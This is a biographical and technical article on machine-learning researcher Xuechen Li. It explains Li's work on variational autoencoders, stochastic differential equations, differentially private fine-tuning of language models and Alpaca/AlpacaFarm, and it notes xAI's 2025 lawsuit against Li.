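# Xuechen Li: machine-learning research at Toronto and Stanford, and work at xAI

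## Early research at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute

Xuechen Li is a machine-learning researcher whose work covers generative models, numerical methods for random processes and the training of language models. Li's first papers came out of the University of Toronto in 2018. By January 2020 Li was in Google's AI Residency, a research training programme, and by May 2021 Li was a student at Stanford University, where Li worked on the private training of language models and on the instruction-following model Alpaca. According to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*, Li earned a PhD in computer science in 2024 and joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February of that year. Li resigned in the summer of 2025. On 28 August xAI sued Li in federal court in California, alleging breach of contract and misappropriation of trade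 secrets, among other claims (*Complaint*, 2025).

Most of this research concerns neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers through repeated small steps. At each step, the training program measures the network's error on some examples and computes the gradient, which describes how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. It then adjusts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the error.

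A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and people can then use it to write or classify text. Pretraining is the first, large-scale training of a model on general data. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a smaller, specific dataset, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, a person or a program scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Post-training is all training after pretraining, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Nearly all of Li's Toronto papers concern how to compute or use gradients, and none of them deal with language models.

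### Studies, affiliations and collaborators

Li holds a bachelor's degree with high distinction in computer science, mathematics and statistics from the University of Toronto, according to *Xuechen Li*, a 2023 biography on Meta's page for its research fellows. The biography gives no dates of study.

In January 2018, *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) listed the University of Toronto's computer science department as its authors' address. A month later, *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) gave a joint address for all four authors at the university and the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto. Li's own tie to Vector is explicit in *Stochastic Runge-Kutta Accelerates Langevin Monte Carlo and Beyond* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which in June 2019 listed each author's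 institutions separately and placed Li at both.

The evidence for Li's time at Google also comes from two papers. *Scalable Gradients for Stochastic Differential Equations* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2020) lists Li at Google Research as a member of the residency. *Learning to Extend Program Graphs to Work-in-Progress Code* (Li, Maddison and Tarlow, 2021) lists Li at Stanford and notes that the work was done during the residency. Neither paper gives the residency's start or end date. Li began the work on stochastic differential equations in the last undergraduate year, so Li most likely finished the degree in 2019, but this is an inference.

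The claim that Li worked under Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer, also lacks support. It appears in a machine-written digest on the website of Caixin Global (2025), which misdates the 2025 lawsuit to 2024. Hinton is not an author of any of the five papers above, and Li's Meta biography names only two advisers, both at Stanford.

David Duvenaud, an associate professor at Toronto and a co-founder of the Vector Institute, was Li's most frequent senior co-author in these years. Duvenaud's curriculum vitae lists four papers with Li between 2018 and 2022, three of them also with Ricky T. Q. Chen. Roger Grosse worked on the disentanglement paper. Murat Erdogdu worked on the 2019 sampling paper with Lester Mackey of Microsoft Research and Denny Wu.

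### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks that together learn to generate data such as images. The encoder turns an image x into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers z, the latent variables. The decoder turns a sample of z back into an image. Training rewards good reconstruction, and it penalises the encoder when its distribution q(z|x) strays from a fixed reference distribution p(z), the prior, in which the latent variables are independent of one another. The quantity to maximise, averaged over the data, is

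E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and positive when they differ. In an ordinary VAE, β = 1 and the expression is a lower bound on the log-probability the model gives to the data.

Li's first paper examined why that bound falls short of the true value. Cremer and colleagues divided the shortfall into two parts. One arises because the encoder can only choose among simple distributions. The other arises because a single network serves every image, although optimising separately for each image would give a better fit. The two parts were about equal on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. On a simplified version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the shared encoder accounted for 37.5 units of log-probability and the simple distributions for 14.8, though the researchers could check only 100 images. Improving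 the encoder therefore looked like the more promising way to reduce the shortfall.

The second paper was about what the latent variables mean. Researchers would like a VAE to be disentangled, so that one latent variable controls the lighting of a face, say, and another its angle. Irina Higgins and colleagues had found in 2017 that a larger penalty, with β above 1, pushes a VAE in this direction. They called the result β-VAE, but it was not clear why a blunt increase in the penalty should have that effect. Chen and colleagues answered by splitting the penalty. Write n for the index of a training image and q(z) for the encoder's distribution averaged over the whole dataset. Then the average penalty is exactly

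I(z; n) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

The first term is the mutual information between the latent variables and the data, or how much z reveals about which image was encoded. The second is the total correlation, which compares the joint distribution of the latent variables with the distribution they would have if they were independent. It is zero only when they are independent. The last term measures how far the distribution of each latent variable, taken alone, is from its prior.

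β-VAE multiplies all three by β. That includes the mutual information, and a heavy penalty there discourages the encoder from recording anything useful about the image. Chen and colleagues argued that the benefit of β-VAE came from the total correlation, because pressure on that term forces the model to look for statistically independent factors. Their variant, β-TCVAE, raises the weight on total correlation and leaves the other two at 1.

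Calculating q(z) at each training step requires too much computation, because it depends on every image in the dataset. A naive estimate from a small batch comes out too low, because the batch will probably miss the one image that produced z. Li and his co-authors always count that image and weight the rest to compensate. Their estimate is still biased, but it needs no extra network, unlike FactorVAE, an equivalent objective that Hyunjik Kim and Andriy Mnih had independently proposed.

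The authors also devised a score for comparing methods, the mutual information gap. For each known factor in a test dataset, they find the two latent variables that carry the most information about it and calculate the difference between those two amounts. The score is the average of these differences over all factors, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A high score means that information about each factor is concentrated in a single variable.

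They tested on synthetic 2D shapes and 3D faces, where the true factors (position, rotation, lighting and so on) are known. β-TCVAE had the highest median score in general, and it modeled the data better than β-VAE as β rose. Across 40 random starting points per setting, lower total correlation was associated with a higher score, strongly for β-TCVAE and less strongly for β-VAE. Removing the mutual-information penalty made no significant difference, which supports tuning the total correlation term instead. On images of chairs, β-TCVAE captured two properties that β-VAE had missed, chair material and the leg rotation of swivel chairs.

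The method was not reliable, though. The better half of the β-TCVAE runs scored well, but the rest could still do poorly. Success also became less likely when the factors in the data were correlated. The β-TCVAE paper reported only some evidence, from simple datasets, of a link between independence and disentanglement, and *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (2024) still calls the rationale for the larger β "not entirely clear". Splitting the penalty into parts shows which part encourages disentanglement, but it does not explain why statistically independent variables should correspond to factors that people find meaningful.

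### Stochastic differential equations

Li's next papers moved from images to random processes. A stochastic differential equation (SDE) describes a quantity X that changes partly by rule and partly by chance, such as the position of a molecule in a liquid or a price in a market:

dX = b(X, t) dt + σ(X, t) dW

The drift b is the predictable part of the motion, and the diffusion σ sets the strength of the noise. W is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose movement over a time h follows a normal distribution with variance h. A computer can only simulate X in small steps. The simplest scheme, Euler–Maruyama, evaluates b and σ at the start of each step and holds them constant until the next.

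The 2019 paper used SDEs to draw random samples from a given probability distribution. For a target density proportional to exp(−f(x)), it used the Langevin equation dX = −∇f(X) dt + √2 dW, whose long-run distribution is the target, but simulating the equation in discrete steps introduces an error. The best known guarantee for the Euler–Maruyama method was roughly d·ε^(−1) steps to come within a distance ε of the target in d dimensions. Li and colleagues proved a guarantee of roughly d·ε^(−2/3) steps for a stochastic Runge–Kutta scheme, which evaluates the gradient of f at two extra points in each step. Ignoring logarithmic factors, reducing the error by a factor of 1,000 then takes 100 times as many steps instead of 1,000 times. The proof requires f to be strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with no flat stretches) and smooth up to its third derivative. In tests on a mixture of two normal distributions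 and on Bayesian logistic regression, the new scheme had a lower final error than Euler–Maruyama at the same step size. A second variant, for some non-convex f, did well in one dimension, but its advantage shrank in higher dimensions. *Accelerating Langevin Monte Carlo via Efficient Stochastic Runge--Kutta Methods beyond Log-Concavity* (2026) later extended Runge–Kutta sampling to a wider class of non-convex problems.

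*Scalable Gradients* dealt with fitting an SDE to data. If neural networks supply b and σ, training needs the gradient of an error that depends on the end of a long simulation. Backpropagation, the standard technique, works back through the simulation and needs the state at every step, so its memory use grows with the number of steps L. An older technique carries the derivatives forward as the simulation runs. It stores almost nothing, but its running time grows with L times D, where D is the number of state variables and parameters, which is very large for a neural network.

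For equations without noise, the adjoint method avoids both problems. It computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards in time from the final state, and it recomputes the earlier states along the way instead of storing them. Chen, Duvenaud and two colleagues applied this method to neural networks in 2018. Li and colleagues extended it to SDEs, where noise creates two difficulties.

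The first difficulty is what it means to run a random process backwards. The usual definition of an integral over noise, due to Itô, evaluates each small interval at its left end. That makes it lopsided in time, and if one simply flips the signs of b and σ and runs the equation back, the path comes out wrong. The Stratonovich definition averages the two ends of the interval. With it, flipping the signs does recover the original path, and the gradient A(t) of the error ℒ with respect to the state at time t satisfies

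A(t) = ∇ℒ(X_T) + ∫ₜᵀ A ∇b dr + ∫ₜᵀ A ∇σ ∘ dW

where T is the end time and the circle marks the Stratonovich integral. The terms under the integrals are products of a vector with a matrix of derivatives, which cost about as much as evaluating b and σ themselves. The parameters enter as extra state variables that never change, so the same backward solve gives their gradient too.

The second difficulty is that the backward pass must use exactly the same noise as the forward pass, and storing the noise would bring back the memory problem. The virtual Brownian tree solves this by storing only a single random seed. If the values of a Brownian path at two times are known, its value at the midpoint follows a normal distribution centred on their average. The algorithm draws that midpoint value, moves into the half of the interval that contains the requested time, and repeats until it is close enough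 to that time. Each draw takes its random number from a key that depends only on the seed and the route through the tree, so a later query for the same time returns the same value. The number of halvings grows with log L.

| Method | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Forward derivatives | constant | L × D |
| Backpropagation through the solver | L | L |
| Stochastic adjoint | constant | L × log L |

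Besides an efficient gradient, training requires a suitable objective, because maximising the fit alone tends to drive σ to zero, making the model deterministic. Li and his coauthors therefore built a VAE whose latent variable is an entire random path. One SDE serves as the prior and another as the encoder's approximate posterior, and the penalty grows with the squared difference between their drifts, relative to σ.

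On three test problems with known answers, the error in the gradient tended to fall as the solver became more precise. With fixed steps, the adjoint method could be much faster than backpropagation on two of the three. The main test on real data used 23 motion-capture recordings of one person walking, with 50 measurements per frame. The model had to predict the rest of a recording from its first three frames. Its mean squared error was 4.03, against 5.98 for a comparable model without noise and 8.09 for the best earlier result quoted in the paper. The dataset was small, with four test sequences, and most models began to overfit badly after about 400 training iterations. The experiments also did not use the virtual Brownian tree, because at this scale there was enough memory to store the noise. Even so, memory use fell by a third to a half compared with backpropagation. The constant-memory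 result therefore comes more from analysis of the algorithm than from these tests.

The authors released their code as torchsde, a library for the machine-learning framework PyTorch. Li wrote the first version of its solvers. The package's page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, describes it as a research project, not an official Google product. The library's examples include the path-valued VAE and a method Li developed with Patrick Kidger and others in 2021, which trains an SDE as a generator against a second network trained to distinguish its output from real data.

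Li's other paper from the residency was about computer code. Programs that predict or repair code work better when given the relations between its parts, such as where a variable was last read, but standard analysis tools cannot find these relations while a programmer is halfway through an edit. Li and colleagues trained a network to predict ten kinds of relation on well-formed Python, then applied it to unfinished code. With the larger training set, a model without the relations predicted the next token (a word or symbol of code) correctly 79.8% of the time. Adding the predicted relations left accuracy about the same, at 79.7%. Accuracy rose to 80.7% only when the researchers fine-tuned the relation predictor together with the rest of the model.

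## Stanford PhD and the private training of language models

At Stanford, Li studied how to train a language model on personal data without the model revealing that data. Li arrived between January 2020 and May 2021. xAI's complaint doesn't give the month of Li's 2024 PhD, but it says Li started at the company on about 26 February that year, so Li either finished the degree very early in 2024 or completed it while working there.

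### Advisers and co-authors

Li's 2023 biography on Meta's site lists two advisers, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Carlos Guestrin. Hashimoto is an assistant professor of computer science who works on the robustness and trustworthiness of machine learning. Guestrin is a professor in the same department and a former senior director of machine learning and AI at Apple, according to Stanford University's *Carlos Ernesto Guestrin*. Li also wrote papers with Percy Liang, another Stanford computer scientist. Hashimoto had earlier worked with Liang as a postdoctoral researcher, according to Schmidt Sciences' profile of Hashimoto.

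Li's co-authors fit this account. The dblp bibliography page *Xuechen Li 0005*, which separates Li from four other researchers of the same name, lists eight papers that Li wrote with Stanford colleagues between 2021 and 2024. Hashimoto co-wrote all eight, Liang four and Guestrin two. Three of the papers are about privacy.

According to Caixin Global's digest, Li was a researcher or intern at Microsoft before joining xAI. Three of Li's co-authors on a 2022 privacy paper worked at Microsoft Research, but the paper lists only Stanford as Li's affiliation.

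### Memorisation and differential privacy

When a company fine-tunes a public pretrained model on its users' chat messages, the text of those messages becomes more probable under the model. From ordinary phrases, the model learns how people chat. But a phone number follows no general pattern, so the model can only predict it by memorising it. Anyone who later types the words that came before the number may get the number back.

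Differential privacy limits how much a single record can affect the result of training. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P(M(X) ∈ Y) ≤ e^ε · P(M(X′) ∈ Y) + δ

for all datasets X and X′ that differ by one record and for every set Y of possible outcomes. Y could be, for example, all the models that complete a certain sentence with a certain phone number. The inequality means that adding or removing the record can multiply the probability of such an outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ.

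A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee. If an outcome has a 1% probability without someone's record, and we ignore δ, adding the record can raise that probability to at most about 1.1% with ε = 0.1, or about 20% with ε = 3. With ε = 8, the probability can rise by a factor of almost 3,000, so the bound has no effect in this example, although it still restricts outcomes that were very unlikely to begin with. Li's experiments used ε = 3 and ε = 8, and Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, describe 8 as "fairly weak". These values are upper limits, so the real leakage may be smaller.

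In Li's experiments, a record was one training example, such as a sentence with its label. Someone who contributed a hundred examples would therefore have a weaker privacy guarantee than someone who contributed one.

### Private gradient descent

The usual way to meet the definition is DP-SGD, a modified form of gradient descent. Each update has five steps:

1. Choose a random batch of examples.
2. Compute the gradient for each example separately. If its length is above a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C.
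3. Add up these clipped gradients.
4. Add random noise to every coordinate of the sum, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC.
5. Divide by the batch size, multiply by the learning rate and subtract the result from the parameters.

In a small example, a model has two parameters, currently (2, 1), and a batch of three examples has gradients (3, 4), (0.6, 0) and (0, −2), with lengths 5, 0.6 and 2. Clipping with C = 1 turns the gradients into (0.6, 0.8), (0.6, 0) and (0, −1), which add up to (1.2, −0.2). If σ = 0.5 and the noise happens to be (0.3, −0.4), the noisy sum is (1.5, −0.6), and dividing by three gives (0.5, −0.2). With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameters move to (1.95, 1.02).

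Without the first example, the clipped sum would have been (0.6, −1) instead of (1.2, −0.2). The difference is a vector of length 1, the most that any example can contribute after clipping. Noise of a similar size makes it hard to tell from the update whether the first example was included. Without clipping, the same example would have shifted the sum by 5, and hiding it would have required noise five times as large.

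Every update leaks a little more information, so the training program has to track the total. In practice, researchers fix ε, δ, the number of updates and the fraction of the data in each batch, then calculate how large σ must be.

### Fine-tuning large language models privately

The noise in step 4 has a typical length of σC√p, where p is the number of parameters. In the example above, that is about 0.7. In the smallest GPT-2, a language model with 125 million parameters, it would be about 5,600, while each example's gradient would still have a length of at most 1. Many researchers therefore believed that private training would fail on large models. Known lower bounds for convex problems, which grow with the number of parameters, supported this belief. So did an earlier attempt to fine-tune the language model BERT privately, which had reported ε of at least 100, a value that guarantees almost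 no privacy.

In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) found that they could avoid most of the loss in performance by changing the settings, the form of the task and the choice of pretrained model. They kept the basic algorithm but used it with Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter.

The most important setting was the batch size. People normally fine-tune language models with small batches and a small learning rate, but this worked badly under differential privacy. The noise is added once per batch, so dividing by a larger batch size shrinks it, while the average of the clipped gradients stays about as large as before. A larger batch requires a somewhat larger σ, but the noise still shrinks overall. For a fixed number of passes through the data, the best results came from large batches with a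 large learning rate. A clipping limit low enough to shorten almost every gradient also helped.

The form of the task mattered most for classification. The standard method puts a new layer on top of the pretrained model and trains it to output a label. Li and his co-authors instead kept the task close to pretraining, in which BERT and its successor RoBERTa learn to fill in missing words. To classify a film review, they added "It is" and a blank, and compared the probabilities of "awesome" and "terrible" filling the blank. At ε = 3 this raised the accuracy of the smaller RoBERTa on film reviews (SST-2) from 86.1% to 91.9%, but it made almost no difference on two other tasks.

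Larger models did better, contrary to the earlier belief. The researchers tuned the settings on the smallest model of each type and reused them for the others, so the comparison did not favour large models. At ε = 3, the smaller RoBERTa reached 82.5% accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and the larger reached 86.4%. The table gives the larger model's accuracy in per cent. RGP, the best earlier method, tries to reduce the noise by restricting updates to fewer dimensions.

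| Task | Training examples | RGP, ε = 8 | Full fine-tuning, ε = 3 | Full fine-tuning, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | under 400,000 | 86.1 | 86.4 | 87.0 |
| QQP: do two questions mean the same? | under 400,000 | 86.7 | 86.4 | 87.5 |
| QNLI: does a sentence answer a question? | over 100,000 | 90.0 | 90.8 | 91.1 |
| SST-2: is a film review positive? | over 60,000 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.8 |

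The margins over RGP are small, but the simplest method, which updates every parameter, still matched or beat one designed to avoid the problem of dimension. The RGP paper had reported much worse results for full fine-tuning, which Li and colleagues traced to a bug in that paper's code.

For text generation they used E2E, a set of more than 40,000 restaurant descriptions written from tables of facts. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written text on a scale up to 100. The smallest GPT-2 scored 61.5 at ε = 3, 63.2 at ε = 8 and 69.5 without privacy. LoRA, which trained only about 150,000 parameters here, scored 63.4 at ε = 8, so updating fewer parameters gave no clear advantage. A model trained privately from scratch scored only 24.2 at ε = 8. The higher scores therefore depended on pretraining, which had no privacy protection.

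The last test was casual conversation, with about 130,000 training entries from the Persona-Chat dataset. DialoGPT-medium, a version of GPT-2 already adapted to dialogue, reached a perplexity of 16.8 at ε = 8. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The non-private winner of ConvAI2, an earlier dialogue competition, had 17.5, and the same DialoGPT model trained without privacy had 14.3. The private model did worse than the competition winner on F1, which measures word overlap with the real reply (17.6 against 19.1). Human raters gave the private model 3.09 on average, against 3.26 for its non-private counterpart, a difference well within the margin of error.

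The ε values are calculated for a single training run, so they do not include the information leaked by trying out many settings on private data. Li and his co-authors tuned the settings on E2E and reused them for the other tasks. They called for researchers to count the privacy loss from tuning when settings cannot be reused this way.

### Ghost clipping

Private training also needs far more memory. Ordinary training computes only the combined gradient of a batch, but clipping seems to require a separate gradient for every example. GPT-2's embedding layer, which turns words into lists of numbers, has about 38 million parameters, so separate gradients for ten examples take about 1.5 gigabytes for that layer alone.

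Lee and Kifer had pointed out in 2020 that clipping needs only the length of each example's gradient. The program uses the lengths to calculate how much to scale each example's contribution, cᵢ = min(1, C/‖∇ℒᵢ‖), where ℒᵢ is the error on example i. It then computes the gradient of the weighted error Σ cᵢℒᵢ, which equals the sum of the clipped gradients. To find the lengths, however, their method still built each example's gradient one layer at a time, which took too much memory for the embedding layer.

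The 2021 paper removed this step for linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of weights W, and embedding layers are a special case of these. Consider one example with T tokens (words or pieces of words). Let aⱼ be the layer's input at token j, a vector of d numbers, and let gⱼ be the gradient of the error with respect to the layer's output there, a vector of p numbers. Training computes both anyway. The gradient for W is the sum over tokens of gⱼaⱼᵀ, a matrix with p × d entries. Its squared length is

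‖∇_W ℒᵢ‖² = Σⱼ Σₖ (aⱼ · aₖ)(gⱼ · gₖ)

The right-hand side uses only products between pairs of tokens, so the large matrix never has to be formed. For example, if two tokens have inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) and output gradients 2 and 1, the gradient for W is 2·(1, 0) + 1·(1, 1) = (3, 1), with squared length 10. The formula gives 1·4 + 2·1 from pairing each token with itself and 2·(1·2) from pairing the two tokens with each other, which also adds up to 10.

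The products fill two T × T tables, which for a text of 300 tokens hold 180,000 numbers, compared with 38 million for the embedding gradient. Li and colleagues estimate that the method cuts the memory for this layer by a factor of at least 22, even for the longest texts GPT-2 accepts. They called it ghost clipping because it never forms the gradient of any individual example.

In their tests, ghost clipping used about a third of the memory of Opacus, a standard library for private training, and almost as little as non-private training. It requires a second backward pass through the network for every batch. On a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, it could fine-tune GPT-2-large, which Opacus could not, and it processed examples about 10% faster than Lee and Kifer's method.

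### Why size need not hurt

The experimental results were puzzling because theory still predicted that private training should get worse as models grow. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, proposed that the effect of model size depends on how many directions the gradients mainly lie in. The noise is spread evenly over all dimensions, so if the model's error hardly changes along most of them, most of the noise does little harm.

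Their condition, restricted Lipschitz continuity, makes this precise. For each number k, it asks for a k-dimensional subspace that captures most of every gradient, so that the part outside the subspace has length at most Gₖ. Ordinary Lipschitz continuity limits only the full length, G₀. The new condition is useful when Gₖ falls quickly as k grows. If Gₖ ≤ G₀k^(−c) for some c above 1/2, then the expected gap between the result of private training and the best possible fit to the data is at most a constant times

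G₀D · (√log(1/δ) / (εn))^(2c/(1+2c))

Here n is the number of examples and D is at least the distance from the starting point to the best solution. The number of parameters does not appear in this bound, whereas the standard bound grows with the square root of that number. With c = 1, eight times as much data cuts the bound to a quarter, however large the model is. The number of updates in the theorem still grows with the size of the model, so larger models still take more computation to train.

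The proof assumes a convex problem, but fine-tuning a neural network is not convex. To test whether something similar happens in language models, the researchers fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa, a compact version of RoBERTa, on the film reviews at ε = 8. They updated about 7 million parameters and recorded the gradients over 2,000 updates. A few directions accounted for most of the gradients' size. When the researchers repeated the training, they confined the gradients to the 100 strongest directions but still added noise across all 7 million parameters. Accuracy was as good as before.

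This makes the explanation plausible for fine-tuning, but the evidence comes from one model and one task. Li and colleagues wrote that it did not fully validate their condition.

### Private information in the pretraining data

Florian Tramèr, a co-author of the 2021 paper, made a more basic criticism a year later with Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini. They argued that models like these should not be called private, because differential privacy protects only the fine-tuning data. The pretraining data comes from the web, and a model can memorise and repeat that too.

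Their main example is a real person, Peter W., whose phone number GPT-2 can complete because he once put it in a report to the government. Suppose a company fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' messages with a very strict ε of 0.1 and advertises the result as private. If Peter W. types his name and sees his number, the company can correctly reply that the guarantee covers only its users' messages, but he is unlikely to be satisfied. GPT-2's training data also included a log of a chat about sensitive political subjects, and the participants probably did not know that it was online.

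Tramèr and colleagues dispute the reply that the harm was already done when the information went online. They argue that a model can spread the information much more widely, just as collecting someone's scattered personal details in one place harms them even if each detail was already public. They also doubt that companies could solve the problem by explaining the guarantee better, since people already struggle to understand differential privacy when there is only one kind of data. They fear that disappointed users would stop trusting it in areas where it covers everything, such as the census.

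The 2021 paper had already conceded much of this point, saying that web text may contain sensitive information and recommending more carefully curated public data for real applications. It also warned that successful private training might encourage companies to collect more user data. The dispute is therefore mainly about what to call such a model, and does not affect the privacy guarantee for the fine-tuning data.

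Tramèr and colleagues also questioned the benchmarks. Li's experiments, like most others, used public text as a stand-in for private data, with models pretrained on other public text. Pretraining might help less with data such as medical records, which may look much less like the web. In later experiments, which the critics discuss in a revised version of their paper, private fine-tuning on two collections of medical images still came close to the best non-private results, although the researchers did not compare it with training from scratch.

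Their remaining objection is that the best private models are too large to run on people's own devices, so users must send their data to a company's servers. This objection applies less to the models in Li's paper, which have hundreds of millions of parameters, than to the much larger ones that followed.

### Later tests and private pretraining

Public pretraining followed by private fine-tuning soon became a standard approach. *Advancing Differential Privacy*, a 2023 overview of the field, describes the accuracy lost by BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 as "only modest". Yu and colleagues reported similar results for language models in the same month as Li's 2021 paper, so experiments by two groups support the main finding.

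Results in the wider field have been less dependable. In *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) tested 11 recent techniques for private training. All 11 gave results consistent with the original papers in the original settings, but only seven fully delivered their claimed improvements on other datasets or models. The random noise makes results vary between runs, so one lucky run can be mistaken for an improvement. The tests all used images, so they do not directly bear on Li's work. The 2021 paper avoided two of the weaknesses Bao and Bindschaedler found by using several tasks and averaging its main comparisons over three runs.

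*VaultGemma* (2025) answers the objection about web data more directly. It describes a language model with 1 billion parameters that Google pretrained entirely with differential privacy, on the same mixture of data as its non-private Gemma 2 models. The paper makes a similar argument to that of Tramèr and his co-authors, that private fine-tuning cannot erase what a model has already memorised. At its release, the model was the largest openly available language model trained this way. However, its privacy guarantee limits the effect of each training record, so a phone number that appears on many web pages is less protected than one that appears once.

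VaultGemma, with 1 billion parameters, is small by current standards, and researchers are still working out how much privacy reduces model quality. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) examines one such loss of quality, the tendency of models to make false statements.

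## Alpaca, AlpacaFarm and simulated human feedback

In 2023 Li turned from privacy to how training makes a language model follow instructions. The companies behind the best chatbots had trained them partly on human preferences. People compared pairs of answers, and training made the preferred kind of answer more likely. The companies published little about their methods. OpenAI had recently revealed that only one of its early instruction-following models, text-davinci-003, had gone through reinforcement learning. An earlier model already worked well without it, so some researchers doubted that reinforcement learning mattered much. University groups could not easily check, because they had no open model of similar ability, no cheap source of human ratings and no tested code for the training methods.

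### Alpaca

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, March 2023) described an instruction-following model that a university could afford to build. Li was one of the five student authors. The team started from LLaMA 7B, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters that Meta had just released. To fine-tune it, they needed thousands of instructions with good answers. They had another model, text-davinci-003, write these, giving it examples from 175 pairs of instructions and answers that people had written for an earlier project, self-instruct. This produced 52,000 different instructions with answers for less than $500. Fine-tuning took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than $100.

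The five students then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written each one. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The result surprised them, and they acknowledged that the test was small. It probably overstated Alpaca's performance. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in *AlpacaFarm* with paid crowdworkers and a wider set of instructions, and Alpaca won only 40.7% of the time.

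Alpaca often stated falsehoods, even more than text-davinci-003 did. In one example it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it had not been since 1974. It could also produce toxic text, stereotypes and well-written misinformation. The researchers prohibited commercial use because they had not designed adequate safety measures, LLaMA's licence did not allow it, and OpenAI's terms banned using its models' output to build competitors.

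The group released the data and the training recipe anyway. They accepted that the recipe would show bad actors what was possible, but judged that researchers would gain more from studying such a model. A public demo used a content filter and put a hidden statistical watermark in the text. The group later took the demo down, citing hosting costs and an inadequate filter, and said the demo had mostly served its purpose.

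### How training from preferences works

Alpaca was trained only on example answers. Rohan Taori called it a "happy surprise" on the way to a bigger project about learning from human feedback (The Sequence, *Rohan Taori on Stanford's Alpaca, Alpaca Farm and the Future of LLMs*). That project was AlpacaFarm, a set of tools for studying preference training without paying people for every experiment. The paper's equal first authors, listed in random order, are Yann Dubois, Li, Taori and Tianyi Zhang. The other authors are Ishaan Gulrajani, Percy Liang, Jimmy Ba of the University of Toronto, and Li's two advisers. The paper does not list individual contributions.

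The process starts with LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned on 10,000 of the Alpaca examples. For each of another 10,000 instructions, this starting model writes two answers and an annotator picks the better one. The researchers then train a reward model, a copy of the starting model that gives an answer a score R instead of writing text. They assume that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B with probability

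P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

and training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, for example, the formula predicts that annotators will choose A about 73% of the time.

The reward model can now score any number of new answers at little cost. In the last step, a reinforcement learning method called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains the language model on 20,000 further instructions to maximise the average of

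R(x, y) − β · log(p(y|x) / p₀(y|x))

Here x is an instruction, y is the model's answer, p is the probability of that answer under the model in training, and p₀ is its probability under the starting model. The second term penalizes moving away from the starting model. This matters because the reward model learned from the starting model's answers, and its scores become less reliable for answers that look very different.

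### Simulated annotators

Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers about $300 per 1,000 comparisons. AlpacaFarm replaces them with simulated annotators, language models prompted to choose between two answers as a human rater would. Of the 13 annotators, five use GPT-4, four use ChatGPT and four use text-davinci-003. They differ in the wording of the prompt, the examples in it and the format of the reply. One is instructed to prefer long answers and another to prefer short ones. AlpacaFarm shuffles the order of each pair because the models tend to favour whichever answer comes first.

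A single GPT-4 prompt would have been simpler, and the best one agreed with people slightly more often than the pool did, but its choices were too consistent. People disagree with one another, and the same person may choose differently on another day. The pool imitates the disagreement between people. To imitate the variation within one person, the researchers replaced half of the choices used in training with coin flips, which reversed 25% of all the choices and meant they had to pay for only half of them.

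Simulated choices therefore cost $12 per 1,000 without the added noise and $6 with it, and the lower figure is a fiftieth of the human price. In the version published at NeurIPS, Dubois and colleagues gave the cost of a whole experiment, including evaluation, as $70 with simulated choices and $3,150 with human ones, 45 times as much.

Without the added noise, the pool of simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a fourth crowdworker. The pool also favored longer answers about as often as people did, choosing them in 64% of cases compared with 62%. The team dropped one crowdworker whose choices agreed with GPT-4's only about half the time, so the human benchmark was not entirely independent of the models. This may have raised the measured agreement a little.

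### Methods compared

The researchers measured each model by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers its answer to that of text-davinci-003. They used 805 instructions from five public test sets, mixed to resemble what people had typed into the Alpaca demo. The first figure for each method in the table uses simulated annotators for both training and judging, and the second uses crowdworkers for both. For models the team did not train on preferences, only the judge differs. The margin of error is one to two percentage points.

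| Model or method | Use of preferences | Simulated win rate (%) | Human win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | commercial model | 79.0 | 69.8 |
| ChatGPT | commercial model | 61.4 | 52.9 |
| PPO | reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| DPO | makes preferred answers more likely, with no separate reward model | 46.8 | – |
| Best-of-1024 | writes 1,024 answers and keeps the one with the highest score | 45.0 | 50.7 |
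| Expert iteration | fine-tunes on the answers that best-of-n selects | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Alpaca | none (52,000 examples) | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| Starting model | none (10,000 examples) | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Binary FeedME | fine-tunes on the preferred answer of each pair | 36.6 | 37.9 |
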